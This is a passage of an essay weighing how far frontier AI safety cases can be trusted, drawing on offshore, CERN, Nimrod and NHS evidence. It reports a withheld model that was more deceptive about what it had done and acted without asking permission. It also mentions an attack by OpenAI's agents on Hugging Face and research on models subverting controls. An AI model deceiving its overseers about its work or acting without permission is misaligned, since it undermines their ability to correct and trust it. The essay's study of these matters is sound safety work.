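# How much weight frontier AI safety cases can bear, given the evidence on assurance cases

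## What a safety case is and how frontier AI developers use it

A safety case is an argument, laid out in explicit steps and backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. It is one kind of assurance case, a broader category that also includes arguments for other properties, such as security or reliability. Regulators of nuclear plants, offshore platforms, railways and military equipment have relied on safety cases for decades. Since 2024, researchers, governments and some developers have tried to apply the practice to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones.

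Definitions of a safety case vary little between authors. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds that the conclusion must be about an outcome. Claims about the product ("the design follows the standard") or the process ("we tested with the best available methods") are not enough, because both could be true of a system that goes on to cause a disaster. The paper also puts the burden of proof on the developer, so the reader assumes the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

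The developer writes the safety case, someone inside or outside the company reviews it, and it then goes to whoever decides whether to build, buy, license or release the system. Sometimes a regulator both reviews the case and makes the decision. In some settings, the developer writes a first version before the system exists and keeps revising it for as long as the system runs.

### The parts of a safety case, in an invented example

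Suppose a developer wants to offer a model, M, to paying customers over the internet, and one worry is that people with no security training will use it to break into the control systems of a water-treatment works. The developer responds with an inability argument, which means arguing that M is safe because it lacks the capabilities needed to cause the harm. M and all the figures below are made up. The layout loosely follows the cyberattack template in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute).

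| Part | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level claim | The single statement that the whole case has to establish | M does not enable people without security training to break into the control systems of a water works |
| Context | The conditions under which the argument holds | Customers reach M only through the developer's servers and cannot retrain it; the case lapses after six months or after any further training |
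| Sub-claims | Narrower claims that together imply the top-level claim | Even with M's help, untrained people stay well below junior security staff (1) at finding unknown weaknesses and (2) at exploiting published ones |
| Evidence | Data or documents that bear directly on the narrowest claims | On 20 practice tasks, ten of each kind, untrained people using M solved 4 on average; junior security staff without M solved 13 |
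| Argument | The reasoning that joins evidence to sub-claims, and sub-claims to the top-level claim | These are the two ways into such a system, and the practice tasks resemble the real work closely enough to stand in for it |
| Defeater | A specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them | An intruder with a stolen password needs neither skill |

The argument in the example takes two steps, which Goemans and colleagues call decomposition and substitution. Decomposition breaks a broad claim into narrower ones, here one for each way in. Substitution replaces a claim that nobody can test directly (M is little help against a real water works) with one that can be tested (M is little help on the practice tasks). The first step relies on the list of ways in being complete, and the second on the tasks being a fair stand-in. A careful author includes each of these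 assumptions in the case as a separate claim.

The stolen password is an objection to the assumption of completeness, so more testing on the same 20 tasks would not resolve it. The case would fail even if the figures of 4 and 13 were accurate. The developer could test whether M helps untrained people trick employees out of their passwords, and add a third sub-claim if M does not. Or it could narrow the top-level claim to break-ins "by technical means", which would repair the logic but leave the water works as exposed as before. Readers of real cases should watch for that kind of narrowing.

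Substitution has its own weakness because testers measure a model with the prompts and tools they have at the time, and a customer with better ones may get it to do more. Buhl and colleagues include a margin in their sketch of an inability case for a year of expected improvement in prompting and tooling. Once actual improvement uses up that margin, the developer must write a new case.

In the same sketch, a risk is unacceptable if the yearly probability of an event with 1,000 or more deaths reaches one in ten million. The sketch is only an illustration, and its writers do not claim that a safety case with this structure would be sound. Goemans and colleagues do not use a number because, they argue, nobody can yet reliably evaluate quantitative risk thresholds for frontier AI. They seem right, since counting the practice tasks a model solves or fails cannot establish a probability as low as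 one in ten million, and a case that inferred one from the other would look more rigorous than it was. With a qualitative threshold, however, two honest reviewers can read the same evidence and disagree about whether the model passes.

Unlike the small example, their template divides cyberattacks into conventional ones, which a developer can list and test for, and novel ones, which it cannot. For novel attacks, the evidence consists of monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the case, and a response plan. So even an "inability" case can rest partly on what the company promises to do later. That matters most for a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download, since no one can recall the copies.

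Authors usually draw the argument as a diagram, in one of two common notations. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) links claims to the evidence for them through arguments that explain why the evidence is enough. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) represents the same kind of argument with six elements (goals, strategies, solutions, context, assumptions and justifications) and two kinds of connector.

### Frameworks, system cards and risk reports

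A safety framework is a developer's policy for assessing and reducing the risks of all its frontier models, whereas a safety case concerns one system. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. Before OpenAI deploys a model that reaches High, the model must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. In May 2026, OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how its practices fit Californian and European legal requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

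A developer can follow its framework fully and still have no safety case. Buhl and colleagues point out that the case must also justify the framework by explaining why the thresholds are set where they are and why a model just below one of them is safe to release. Because OpenAI's policy uses the word "sufficiently", somebody has to argue that the safeguards on a particular model are sufficient, and a safety case would contain that argument.

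A system card is a document that a developer publishes alongside a model to describe the model, its test results and its safeguards. It may contain much of the evidence for a safety case, but it need not contain the argument. For example, a card can report a result like 4 tasks out of 20 without explaining why 4 is low enough.

A risk report, which is a developer's published assessment of the risk from its models, comes closer to a safety case because it reaches a conclusion about risk. The developer may or may not argue for that conclusion with a full safety case. Readers can't tell from the title, so they need to check for a top-level claim, a stated context and a traceable path from the conclusion to the evidence.

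### How the idea reached frontier AI

The early history of frontier AI safety cases falls mostly in 2024, and that year's models are long out of date, but safety cases began much earlier in other industries. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, assurance traditionally meant following specific design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that following rules did not push developers to examine the safety of their systems comprehensively, and the safety case emerged as the alternative. It later spread to defence, aerospace, software and autonomous vehicles.

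In 2024, Clymer and colleagues set out arguments that a developer of advanced AI might make. Goemans and colleagues list four types from that work: inability, control, trustworthiness and deference. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model might be dangerous on its own but claims that existing safeguards prevent the harm. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause the harm despite those safeguards but claims that it will consistently behave well. In a deference argument, the developer relies on the judgement of other AI systems that it has reason to believe.

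Buhl and colleagues recommended safety cases to companies and governments later the same year. They reasoned that outsiders can find flaws more easily in an explicit argument than in an implicit one, and that a method that lets developers choose the evidence will not become outdated each time the technology changes. They acknowledged that there is little empirical evidence for the method's effectiveness and that critics say it gives false assurance. Their argument therefore relied a good deal on the analogy with other industries.

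The UK institute started a research programme on safety cases, and the cyber template is one of its products. The institute planned to write templates for single risks and eventually combine them into a full case, because a case covering every risk over a model's whole life did not seem feasible in 2024. Developers also showed interest. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes a requirement from Anthropic's policy of that year for an "affirmative case" that names the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. This is nearly a safety case under another name, though Anthropic has since replaced that version of the policy.

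### What developers have now

Google DeepMind has published a scheming inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025. Scheming means that a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, and the company argues that this model lacks the abilities it would need to do serious harm in that way. The case does not cover misuse by criminals, so under the cyber template it would form only one branch of a full safety case. Its finding of inability also does not support any claim about a more capable successor. Publication alone does not establish that the argument decided the release. An outsider would also need to know who read the case before the release and what they would have done if it had failed.

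Anthropic publishes risk reports, which assess the risk from its models, under the 2026 version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Each report needs the check described above before anyone treats it as a safety case. The same doubt about decisions applies, because a risk report can explain a release that management had already decided on.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives.) The guidelines cover only this stage, not a model's use inside the company or its release to the public, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The paper followed a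 July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The technical part of the guidelines covers training that does not reward cheating, sandboxes (sealed computing environments) that contain the model, and live monitoring that can pause a run automatically. The operational part is more unusual. According to the Chinese-language report IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the run. Managers in charge of the run should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. The guidelines also call for "pre-mortems", a search for what the safety-case literature calls defeaters, in which dissenters write down in advance how the run might go wrong.

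OpenAI does not claim that these practices add up to a safety case. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said in September that it was still working on the framework to codify its practices. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the newsletter writer thezvi thought full adoption would be a large improvement but still would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The definition of a safety case supports him, because a list of good practices only describes a process, and somebody must still argue that a run which follows all of them is safe enough.

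By November OpenAI's language had changed. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, an OpenAI system that can cut off a research job's access to a model within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now be linked to an approved safety case. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, lists safety cases among the processes the company has "introduced" and says a model needs a safety review to move from research to internal use and from there to release.

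Within about six weeks, safety cases went from an aspiration to a requirement for running an ordinary research job. OpenAI's documents may have improved very quickly. It seems at least as likely that "safety case" now means something less thorough than a nuclear engineer would recognise, because a large laboratory runs so many of these jobs that either one case covers a whole class of them or approval is fast. An outsider could tell which explanation is right from the contents of an approved case and the number of refusals.

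OpenAI did hold back a model that autumn, GPT-6.1 Astra, but the public explanation rests on test results. OpenAI's head of safety systems told the *Wall Street Journal*, in remarks quoted by thezvi, that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The decision became public around the time of the September guidelines, before the framework was written. The November post mentions the held-back model and the new safety cases in neighbouring sentences but does not connect them. On this record, no safety case is known to have decided a release at OpenAI either.

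Outsiders have begun to test some of the claims behind safety cases. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of 16 November, names four organisations that will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI describes the work as "complementing our safety cases". Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. The team's four questions would serve well as sub-claims in a safety case about scheming: that training gave the model no incentive to subvert its controls, that hard testing does not bring out such behaviour, that none has occurred in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

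On 30 November OpenAI went further and proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Like a safety case, this puts the burden of proof on the developer. The first threshold would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Common benchmarks include perplexity, which measures how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Such a score could be evidence in a safety case, but the case would still need an argument linking the score to safety.

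### Three decisions

Anyone who receives a safety case has to decide how far to trust it. The best basis for trust would be outcome evidence, meaning data on whether using safety cases made accidents or harms rarer. Without it, the reader has to rely on intermediate outcomes, which are measurable steps toward safety such as flaws found, designs changed or decisions altered. A safety case that changed nothing may still be correct, but the reader has less reason to rely on it.

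A regulator, or a developer writing its own rules, must also decide whether to require only the safety case document or to add external review, in which people who do not work for the developer examine the case. It could go further and commission a counter-case, a structured argument by a reviewer that the safety case does not justify the decision. External reviews and counter-cases take time and require access to confidential material, and requiring them for every research job would probably produce mere paperwork.

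A pilot could measure things that nobody now knows about AI safety cases, and the remaining decision is which of them to study. The most useful number would be the false-pass rate, which is the share of unacceptable systems whose safety cases reviewers accept, but it is hard to observe directly. An easier start is to use seeded flaws, which are errors that the experimenter deliberately places in a case to measure how often reviewers find them. In the case for M, the experimenter could delete the line about the stolen password, state that the list of ways in is complete, and count how many reviewers object.

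## What the record of established industries supports

The evidence from older industries is worth reviewing before anyone pays for a pilot study of AI safety cases. It falls into four grades, listed here from strongest to weakest.

| Grade | What it can show | What the established industries have |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of accident rates | Whether accidents became rarer where regulators required safety cases, provided that little else changed | Nothing that isolates the effect of safety cases; the UK offshore regime comes closest |
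| Controlled experiment | Whether people do a task better with a safety case than without one | Small studies of parts of the method |
| Documented case | What a safety case did in one project, and how | Among others, a case for a particle accelerator and the inquiry into a military aircraft lost in 2006 |
| Expert opinion | What experienced people believe, and where they see problems | Surveys, interviews and literature reviews, mostly favourable |

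The order applies to studies of equal quality. When a whole industry changed its behaviour at once after a disaster, a comparison of accident rates before and after can be less informative than a careful experiment.

### Habli, Alexander and Hawkins on the evidence

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins conclude in *Safety Cases* (2021) that the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases is weak. They work at the University of York, where researchers developed many of the concepts behind safety cases in the 1990s, so this conclusion does not come from opponents of the method.

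Habli and colleagues found very little systematic research on whether safety cases improve safety. The main NASA-sponsored study of effectiveness relies on published literature and practitioners' accounts of their own work. Other publications describe successful large projects that used safety cases, but Habli and colleagues call these "little more than detailed anecdotes". The projects also differ too much to compare easily.

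The gap has practical causes. Companies rarely publish their safety cases and often cannot share the data behind them. Funders have shown little interest in this labour-intensive research, and senior managers are unlikely to approve assuring the same system twice so that researchers can compare the results. Most other safety methods have the same problem. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway acknowledge a similar lack of evidence for the software standards that safety cases would supplement or replace. Aviation software has a good safety record, but little evidence shows whether the standards are responsible for it. A regulator who rejects safety cases for lack of proof therefore can't assume that the alternative has been proven.

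Habli and colleagues also doubt that a useless safety case would be harmless, because a company is likely to pay for it with money from other safety work. A decision-maker therefore needs to know whether a safety case does more good than the same effort spent on, say, testing or stricter design rules. Habli and colleagues propose a research programme to find out, but nobody had answered the question when they wrote.

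### Accident rates and the UK offshore regime

Safety cases are hard to judge by accident rates because regulators tend to require them where accidents are severe and rare. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) gives this as one reason why there is no conclusive evidence on whether they work, citing work by Sujan and Habli on healthcare.

Suppose, for illustration, that an industry has one disaster every 20 years on average, and that safety cases halve that rate. If disasters strike independently, the chance of a decade without one rises from about 61% to 78%, so a decade without a disaster is weak evidence that safety improved. The industry would need about 120 years without a disaster before its record favoured the lower rate by 20 to 1. Smaller events, such as gas leaks, would provide more data, but measures that prevent leaks may not prevent explosions.

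The UK offshore industry is the most natural place to look for an effect of safety cases, because the law changed on a known date. On 6 July 1988, an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations, the first of which was that regulations should require operators to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). The regulations took effect on 31 May 1993. After a transitional period that ended on 30 November 1995, operators could not legally run an installation unless the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), had accepted its safety case.

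HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) draws on five studies, three of them by outside researchers from Aberdeen University. It concludes that the regulations were improving how the industry managed safety, and reports "evidence of a substantial reduction in risk".

That last finding is a fall in calculated risk, not in recorded accidents. It comes from an in-house study of the risk figures in a limited number of the safety cases that HSE had assessed, and the companies that submitted those figures needed HSE's acceptance to keep operating. The fall may well reflect real improvements to the platforms, but it cannot independently confirm that safety cases work. HSE mentioned accident statistics only as a possible addition to a fuller evaluation planned for 1996.

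The Aberdeen survey of senior managers is more informative. It covered 21 companies: 16 that operated oil and gas platforms and five that owned mobile drilling rigs. Nine said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, meaning the procedures and responsibilities through which a company controls its risks. Ten of the other 12 named the Cullen Report as the main influence. One respondent called the arrival of the regulations a "happy coincidence", because the company was already developing its management system. Managers generally expected the changes to improve safety in the long term, but they could not separate this effect from other causes of falling accident rates.

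There were many such causes. Companies modified existing platforms and changed the design of new ones soon after the disaster. Regulations made in 1989 required emergency valves on pipelines. Responsibility for offshore safety moved from the Department of Energy to HSE. General rules on managing health and safety at work followed in 1992, and offshore rules on fire, explosion and emergency response in 1995. Some of the larger companies were also adopting company-wide quality management for business reasons. The memory of 167 deaths must also have affected everyone from executives to drill crews.

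A longer series of accident figures would not remove the difficulty, because the regime kept changing. The government replaced the original regulations in 2005 and again in 2015. The 2015 version added the requirements of a European directive, according to HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. Comparing countries has similar problems. Paterson reports in *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* that, after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 in the Gulf of Mexico, some people called for the United States to replace its prescriptive rules with something closer to the British regime, but one disaster under American rules does not establish that British rules would have prevented it.

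Accepted safety cases did not guarantee good practice either. Nineteen years after Piper Alpha, a three-year study condemned the standards of North Sea operators, according to Lloyd's List's *HSE sounds alarm over UK offshore rig safety standards*. For more than a decade by then, the law had required every installation to have an accepted safety case.

The offshore record therefore provides decent evidence that the regulations affected how some companies managed safety. Nine of 21 companies said so to independent researchers under a promise of anonymity. The record provides no usable estimate of the effect on accidents.

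### Controlled experiments

Experimental evidence is even scarcer, and the existing experiments test only components of the method. In one, 31 master's students judged how confidence in the evidence should combine into confidence in a claim. The researchers compared their own mathematical rules with the students' answers and found the rules about as accurate as the students were consistent. This result is useful for designing a scoring tool, but it doesn't show whether having a safety case helps a reviewer catch dangerous systems.

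Evidence is also lacking on safety cases written in formal logic, which a computer could check. Graydon surveyed the literature and found it unclear whether formalisation improves the arguments or justifies its cost. It might reduce their value, because fewer people can read formal logic and object to the argument. A regulator should not give a case extra credit for using formal logic until someone has tested whether it helps.

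### A safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider

The best measured of the documented cases is a study of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, near Geneva. Its particle beams carry enough energy to wreck the machine, so a protection system monitors them and diverts them into a large graphite block if anything goes wrong. Viger, Joyce and colleagues built an assurance case for that system and kept a record of the work, which they report in *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (2025).

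Three engineers from Critical Systems Labs, a Canadian firm that specialises in assurance cases, and one doctoral student wrote the case from public documents. The top-level claim was that the protection system prevents damage from potential beam losses. They divided this claim into four branches, one for each main subsystem. They used eliminative argumentation, which involves writing possible objections, called defeaters, into the diagram and then trying to answer each one with evidence. For example, one claim was that the graphite block will safely absorb the beam. Its defeater was that an unusually dense beam could overheat the block, and the team answered with the block's heat limits and the rule that the block must cool before the next experiment.

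The finished argument had 506 elements, of which 105 were defeaters. It took 91.9 working days, including the time spent learning how the system worked but not the time CERN experts spent checking the result. Viger and colleagues call this negligible beside the ten years it took to build the collider and the roughly $200 million spent on the protection system. The comparison shows that a large project can spare the time for an assurance case. It does not show that the time was well spent, because those days could have gone to another kind of safety review, and the study did not test one.

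The team had marked 15 defeaters as unresolved or unexplored in the public documents. Three senior CERN experts then explained how the system already dealt with five of them. The other ten were relevant concerns that the documents did not cover in detail. Outsiders who assess an AI developer from its published reports may likewise count gaps that the developer has already addressed.

These ten defeaters are the study's main evidence of usefulness. They were missing from the public documents, but CERN's internal documents may have covered them, and the study does not report that CERN changed the machine's design in response.

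Viger and colleagues also calculate that the team identified 102 of the 108 relevant defeaters, or 94%. The 108 include only defeaters that the team or the CERN reviewers thought of, so a danger that both groups overlooked would not lower the score, even though that kind of danger matters most. The groups were also not fully independent, because the firm had audited parts of the protection system for CERN between 2009 and 2012, and three CERN employees co-wrote the paper.

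None of this can show an effect on accidents. The team wrote the case for a machine that CERN had already designed, built and operated, so the case could not have influenced the original design. The study had no similar accelerator without an assurance case for comparison, and it did not follow the collider's accident record afterwards. It acknowledges that a single case may not generalise and predicts that less mature systems will produce lower scores. The study does show that a skilled team, starting from documents, can produce a list of doubts that the system's own experts consider relevant, which counts in the method's favour for a developer deciding whether to try it.

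### How the Nimrod safety case went wrong

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod MR2, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had probably ignited on a hot air duct. The danger came from the aircraft's design and from modifications made years earlier, so it was already present when BAE Systems, the manufacturer, prepared a safety case for the fleet between 2001 and 2005.

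The failure began with a widespread belief among the people involved that the Nimrod, which had flown for more than 30 years, was "safe anyway". The safety case then only had to document what they already believed, and Haddon-Cave found that the work became a paperwork exercise as a result. An engineer who expects to find nothing has little reason to check every place where a fuel pipe passes a hot surface. The safety case missed this hazard, which was enough to destroy the aircraft.

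BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", but gave its customer, a project team at the Ministry of Defence, the impression that the work was finished. The team accepted it, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the sign-off without properly checking the reports. Each organisation could take comfort from the others' involvement, although none had established that the aircraft was safe.

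The safety case turned the assumption that the Nimrod was safe into a formal conclusion. Anyone who later asked whether the aircraft was safe could be shown the completed document, backed by an independent adviser. It added little knowledge about the fire risk, but it gave people a seemingly stronger reason to stop worrying about it.

It is less clear what would have happened without the safety case. The fuel and the hot duct would still have been close together, and perhaps nobody would have examined them. Haddon-Cave judged that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. He made that judgement with hindsight, so it cannot count as evidence that competent cases generally prevent accidents. He wanted to keep the method but make the documents shorter and more practical, and he proposed calling them "risk cases" so that their writers would start from the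 danger.

### Leveson's objection and the reply

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that this kind of failure is built into the task. People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe and to interpret ambiguous evidence the same way, which psychologists call confirmation bias. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she points out that an engineer who has to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence of safety. In traditional hazard analysis, the same engineer has to find out how the system could cause harm, and so may notice different things in the same data.

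Her objection implies that even a well-funded and sincere safety case could mislead. Commercial pressure would make the bias worse, but the bias would exist without it.

Supporters of safety cases reply that a good case develops alongside the system, so engineers can use it to find problems while there is still time to change the design. Habli and colleagues reject criticism that assumes safety cases are only ever written at the end, though they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. This is a fair description of good practice, but the Nimrod could not benefit from it because its safety case came decades after its design. An AI developer that writes the case after training a model and announcing a release date will not benefit either.

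Their other reply is that the method can make people search for doubts. *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases*, a NASA report, accepts that an assurance case cannot provide unequivocal proof and discusses ways to counteract confirmation bias. The CERN team used one of these, eliminative argumentation, to record 105 doubts, nine of which it initially left as unresolved risks. An author who only wanted reassurance would be unlikely to record so many. But the consultants would have lost nothing if the collider had failed the assessment, and nobody has shown that the format works as well for authors whose employer is waiting to sell the product.

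Leveson's argument also has not been tested directly. No experiment has given matched groups of engineers the same system, asked one group to argue that it is safe and the other to find how it could fail, and counted the hazards each missed. Her explanation fits Nimrod closely, but ordinary carelessness would fit it too. On present evidence, confirmation bias is a good reason to give someone the explicit job of arguing against a safety case, but not yet a good reason to prohibit safety cases.

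In the offshore evaluation, workers told the Aberdeen researchers that they felt more confident about safety once installations needed an accepted safety case, and HSE listed this among its main findings. Their confidence may have been justified, but people relying on the Nimrod safety case would presumably have reported the same confidence, so the finding does not by itself show that installations became safer.

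### What practitioners believe

Most of the favourable evidence is expert opinion. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) described twelve uses of assurance cases in different fields. Their later study, *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (2017), examined whether the method works and drew seven claims from published literature and interviews with experts. *When Assurance Cases Are Needed For Security* (Winstead, 2025) summarises how well each claim held up. Winstead is a security engineer at MITRE, a non-profit that advises the US government.

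| Claim about assurance cases | Result, in Winstead's summary |
|---|---|
| They succeed where they are suitable | Well-founded, on historical grounds and by expert consensus |
| They are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone | Easy to substantiate |
| They allocate responsibility better than earlier practice did | Appears well backed |
| They organise information more effectively than conventional methods | True with caveats, because the rigour can make them less accessible |
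| They address modern certification challenges | Largely well supported, especially for complex or innovative systems |
| They offer a more efficient path to certification | Maybe, once an organisation has experience |
| They provide a practical, robust way to establish due diligence | Appears well-founded |

None of the seven claimed benefits is a reduction in accidents. Several concern how well a company runs its certification, and a company could gain all of those without making its product safer. Due diligence, for example, protects a company after an accident. Comprehensiveness comes closest to safety, since an engineer who examines more of a system is more likely to find its faults, but more coverage is still only an intermediate outcome.

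The claim that assurance cases succeed where they are suitable is hard to disprove, because a supporter can always say after a failure that the setting was unsuitable. Testing it requires defining suitable settings in advance. As a starting point, Winstead says that checklists and fixed rules are adequate for established technology with a simple design and limited consequences, while novel, complex and safety-critical systems need an explicit argument. Frontier AI clearly belongs in the second group. However, that is mainly a reason to expect fixed rules to fail for frontier AI, and safety cases may fail there as well.

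Interviews and literature reviews can show whether experienced people find a method useful, how they think it helps and what obstacles they meet. Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018) interviewed nine practitioners for *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, enough to collect ideas but too few to estimate how common a view is. The central problem, which more interviews would not solve, is that an engineer who wrote a safety case for a system that never failed does not know whether the system would have failed without it. People who dislike the method may also have left the field, and companies have good reasons not to publish their embarrassing cases.

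Expert opinion still deserves some weight. If safety cases were plainly useless, more practitioners would probably complain, as offshore managers did about bureaucracy and about having to write separate cases for identically designed installations. A favourable consensus is a reason to try the method and study it, but it does not justify treating an accepted safety case as a measurement of risk.

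### Cost and length

The benefits of safety cases also have to justify their cost. HSE estimated that complying with the offshore regulations would cost the industry between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion by the end of 1995, near the lower end of its forecast. The estimate covers repairs and improvements to installations as well as writing the cases. Spending on repairs is evidence that the safety cases had a practical effect, which spending on extra pages may not be.

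The practice is oldest in the UK nuclear industry, where complaints about cost are louder. The government asked John Fingleton, an economist and former head of the Office of Fair Trading, to lead a review. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* concluded that regulation had become too complex and risk-averse, and that it encouraged process at the expense of outcomes, making projects slower and more expensive than the actual risks justified.

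The review covers the whole system, including planning and environmental rules, so it does not show how much safety cases alone cost or that shorter ones would be equally safe. But it identifies an incentive that AI regulators could easily reproduce. Officials pay little of the cost of any extra analysis they request, but may be blamed for an accident if they don't request it. Safety cases will therefore tend to get longer, and so harder to challenge, whether or not the extra pages help anyone find a flaw.

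### Three separate conclusions

No study has isolated an effect of safety cases on accidents, and the official evaluation that reported lower risk relied on calculations from the safety cases themselves. Policymakers should therefore not count the adoption of safety cases as a reduction in AI risk, and their use at nuclear power stations is a weak reason to trust one.

No one has shown that safety cases are useless, either. The accidents they are meant to prevent are so rare that even a large benefit could go undetected for decades, and hardly anyone has run studies that could detect smaller effects. Nine offshore companies said the regulations had influenced how they managed safety, and the CERN team found doubts that experts took seriously. This is enough to justify trying safety cases for frontier AI, provided they do not displace testing or safeguards that have better evidence behind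 them.

The evidence that bad safety-case practice can mislead is stronger, although it comes largely from one thoroughly investigated accident. The Nimrod accident shows that a manufacturer, a customer and an independent adviser can all support a safety case that missed a fatal hazard, but nobody knows how often this happens. Until someone finds out, a reader who receives an accepted safety case should ask who tried to prove it wrong and what they found.

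## What happened when new fields adopted safety cases

Nuclear and offshore companies and their regulators have had decades to learn how to write and review safety cases. Frontier AI developers are only starting, so their early attempts may look more like those of other newcomers. Two recent examples are hospitals in England and Scotland, which tried safety cases without any legal requirement, and the owners of high-rise flats in England, who must now use them by law.

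### The hospital programme

Between 2011 and 2016, teams at nine National Health Service hospital sites tried to write safety cases for clinical pathways, the sequences of steps through which patients receive a particular kind of care. This was part of Safer Clinical Systems, a programme that a team at Warwick University developed with money from the Health Foundation, a charity. *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (Liberati, Martin and colleagues, 2023) evaluates the programme and describes it as the first documented attempt to apply safety cases to clinical pathways. Until then, health services had used safety cases only occasionally, for things like medical devices and information systems.

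Seven English sites and one Scottish site took part in the main phase, which ended in 2014. Five continued into a second phase, joined by a ninth site. The sites' projects included reducing prescribing errors, handing patients over safely between daytime and out-of-hours staff, and recognising sepsis in the emergency department.

Each team of clinical staff mapped its pathway, searched it for hazards with methods borrowed from other industries, and chose ways to control them. The team then had to write a safety case that ended with a "safety claim" about how safe the pathway now was. It also had to explain, in a "confidence argument", how it had made the risks as low as reasonably practicable, the usual British test, which requires taking every reasonable measure to reduce risk. In the main phase, the teams had in-person training, a reference manual, telephone support and expert advisers.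 In the second phase, they had less tailored help and had to build on what they had learned.

The hospital's own executives and board were the main readers of its safety cases, and no regulator was in place to reject a weak one. An AI developer whose own managers review its safety cases is in much the same position.

Liberati and colleagues conducted 143 interviews between November 2012 and June 2016, 128 with team members and programme leaders and 15 with executives or board members. They also observed the teams at work for more than 850 hours and analysed 13 finished safety cases. The fourteenth site struggled to carry out the programme and never produced one. The Health Foundation funded both the programme and its evaluation, but the findings are too critical to suggest that this softened them.

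### What the teams found and what they wrote

The search for hazards went well. Team members liked having to follow a patient's whole route instead of looking at one department, and one participant was surprised to learn how colleagues in the same hospital actually worked. The 11 safety cases that gave a number listed a median of 22 hazards, with a range of 5 to 99. These counts depend partly on how finely a team divides its pathway, so they are a poor measure of whether one hospital is more dangerous than another. The teams found some hazards that had been hidden, and they could fix many of those that came from poor planning, bad communication or unclear responsibility.

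Writing the safety case was harder. A pathway can involve dozens of machines, computer systems, guidelines and meetings. Teams could assess each one separately, but found it much harder to work out how they might interact, or even to decide where the pathway began and ended. Staff were also unsure what the document should emphasise and what counted as good evidence. These difficulties lasted well into the second phase, so a single round of training had not been enough.

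In the finished documents, the teams described hazards much better than they argued for safety. Liberati and colleagues found that none of the 13 documents made an unambiguous safety claim backed by a strong argument. No site explicitly discussed whether its risks were as low as reasonably practicable, although the format called for this. Some teams listed what they had done instead of stating how safe the pathway had become. Others compared the risk from each hazard before and after their changes but drew no conclusion about the whole pathway. Several sites claimed improvements, but statistical checks did not always support these claims.

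One team reported 99 ways its pathway could fail, said reliability was still below an acceptable level, and called for radical redesign. Strictly speaking, this was a failed safety case, because it argued that the system was not safe enough. It may still have been among the most useful of the 13 for a hospital board, though a scheme that counts only accepted cases would record it as a failure.

Some of the teams had a reason to be this frank, because they hoped that evidence of danger would win them attention and money from senior managers. One team told its board that its processes were unsafe. The people who write AI safety cases, by contrast, usually work for a company that wants to release the model.

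### Hazards beyond the hospital's control

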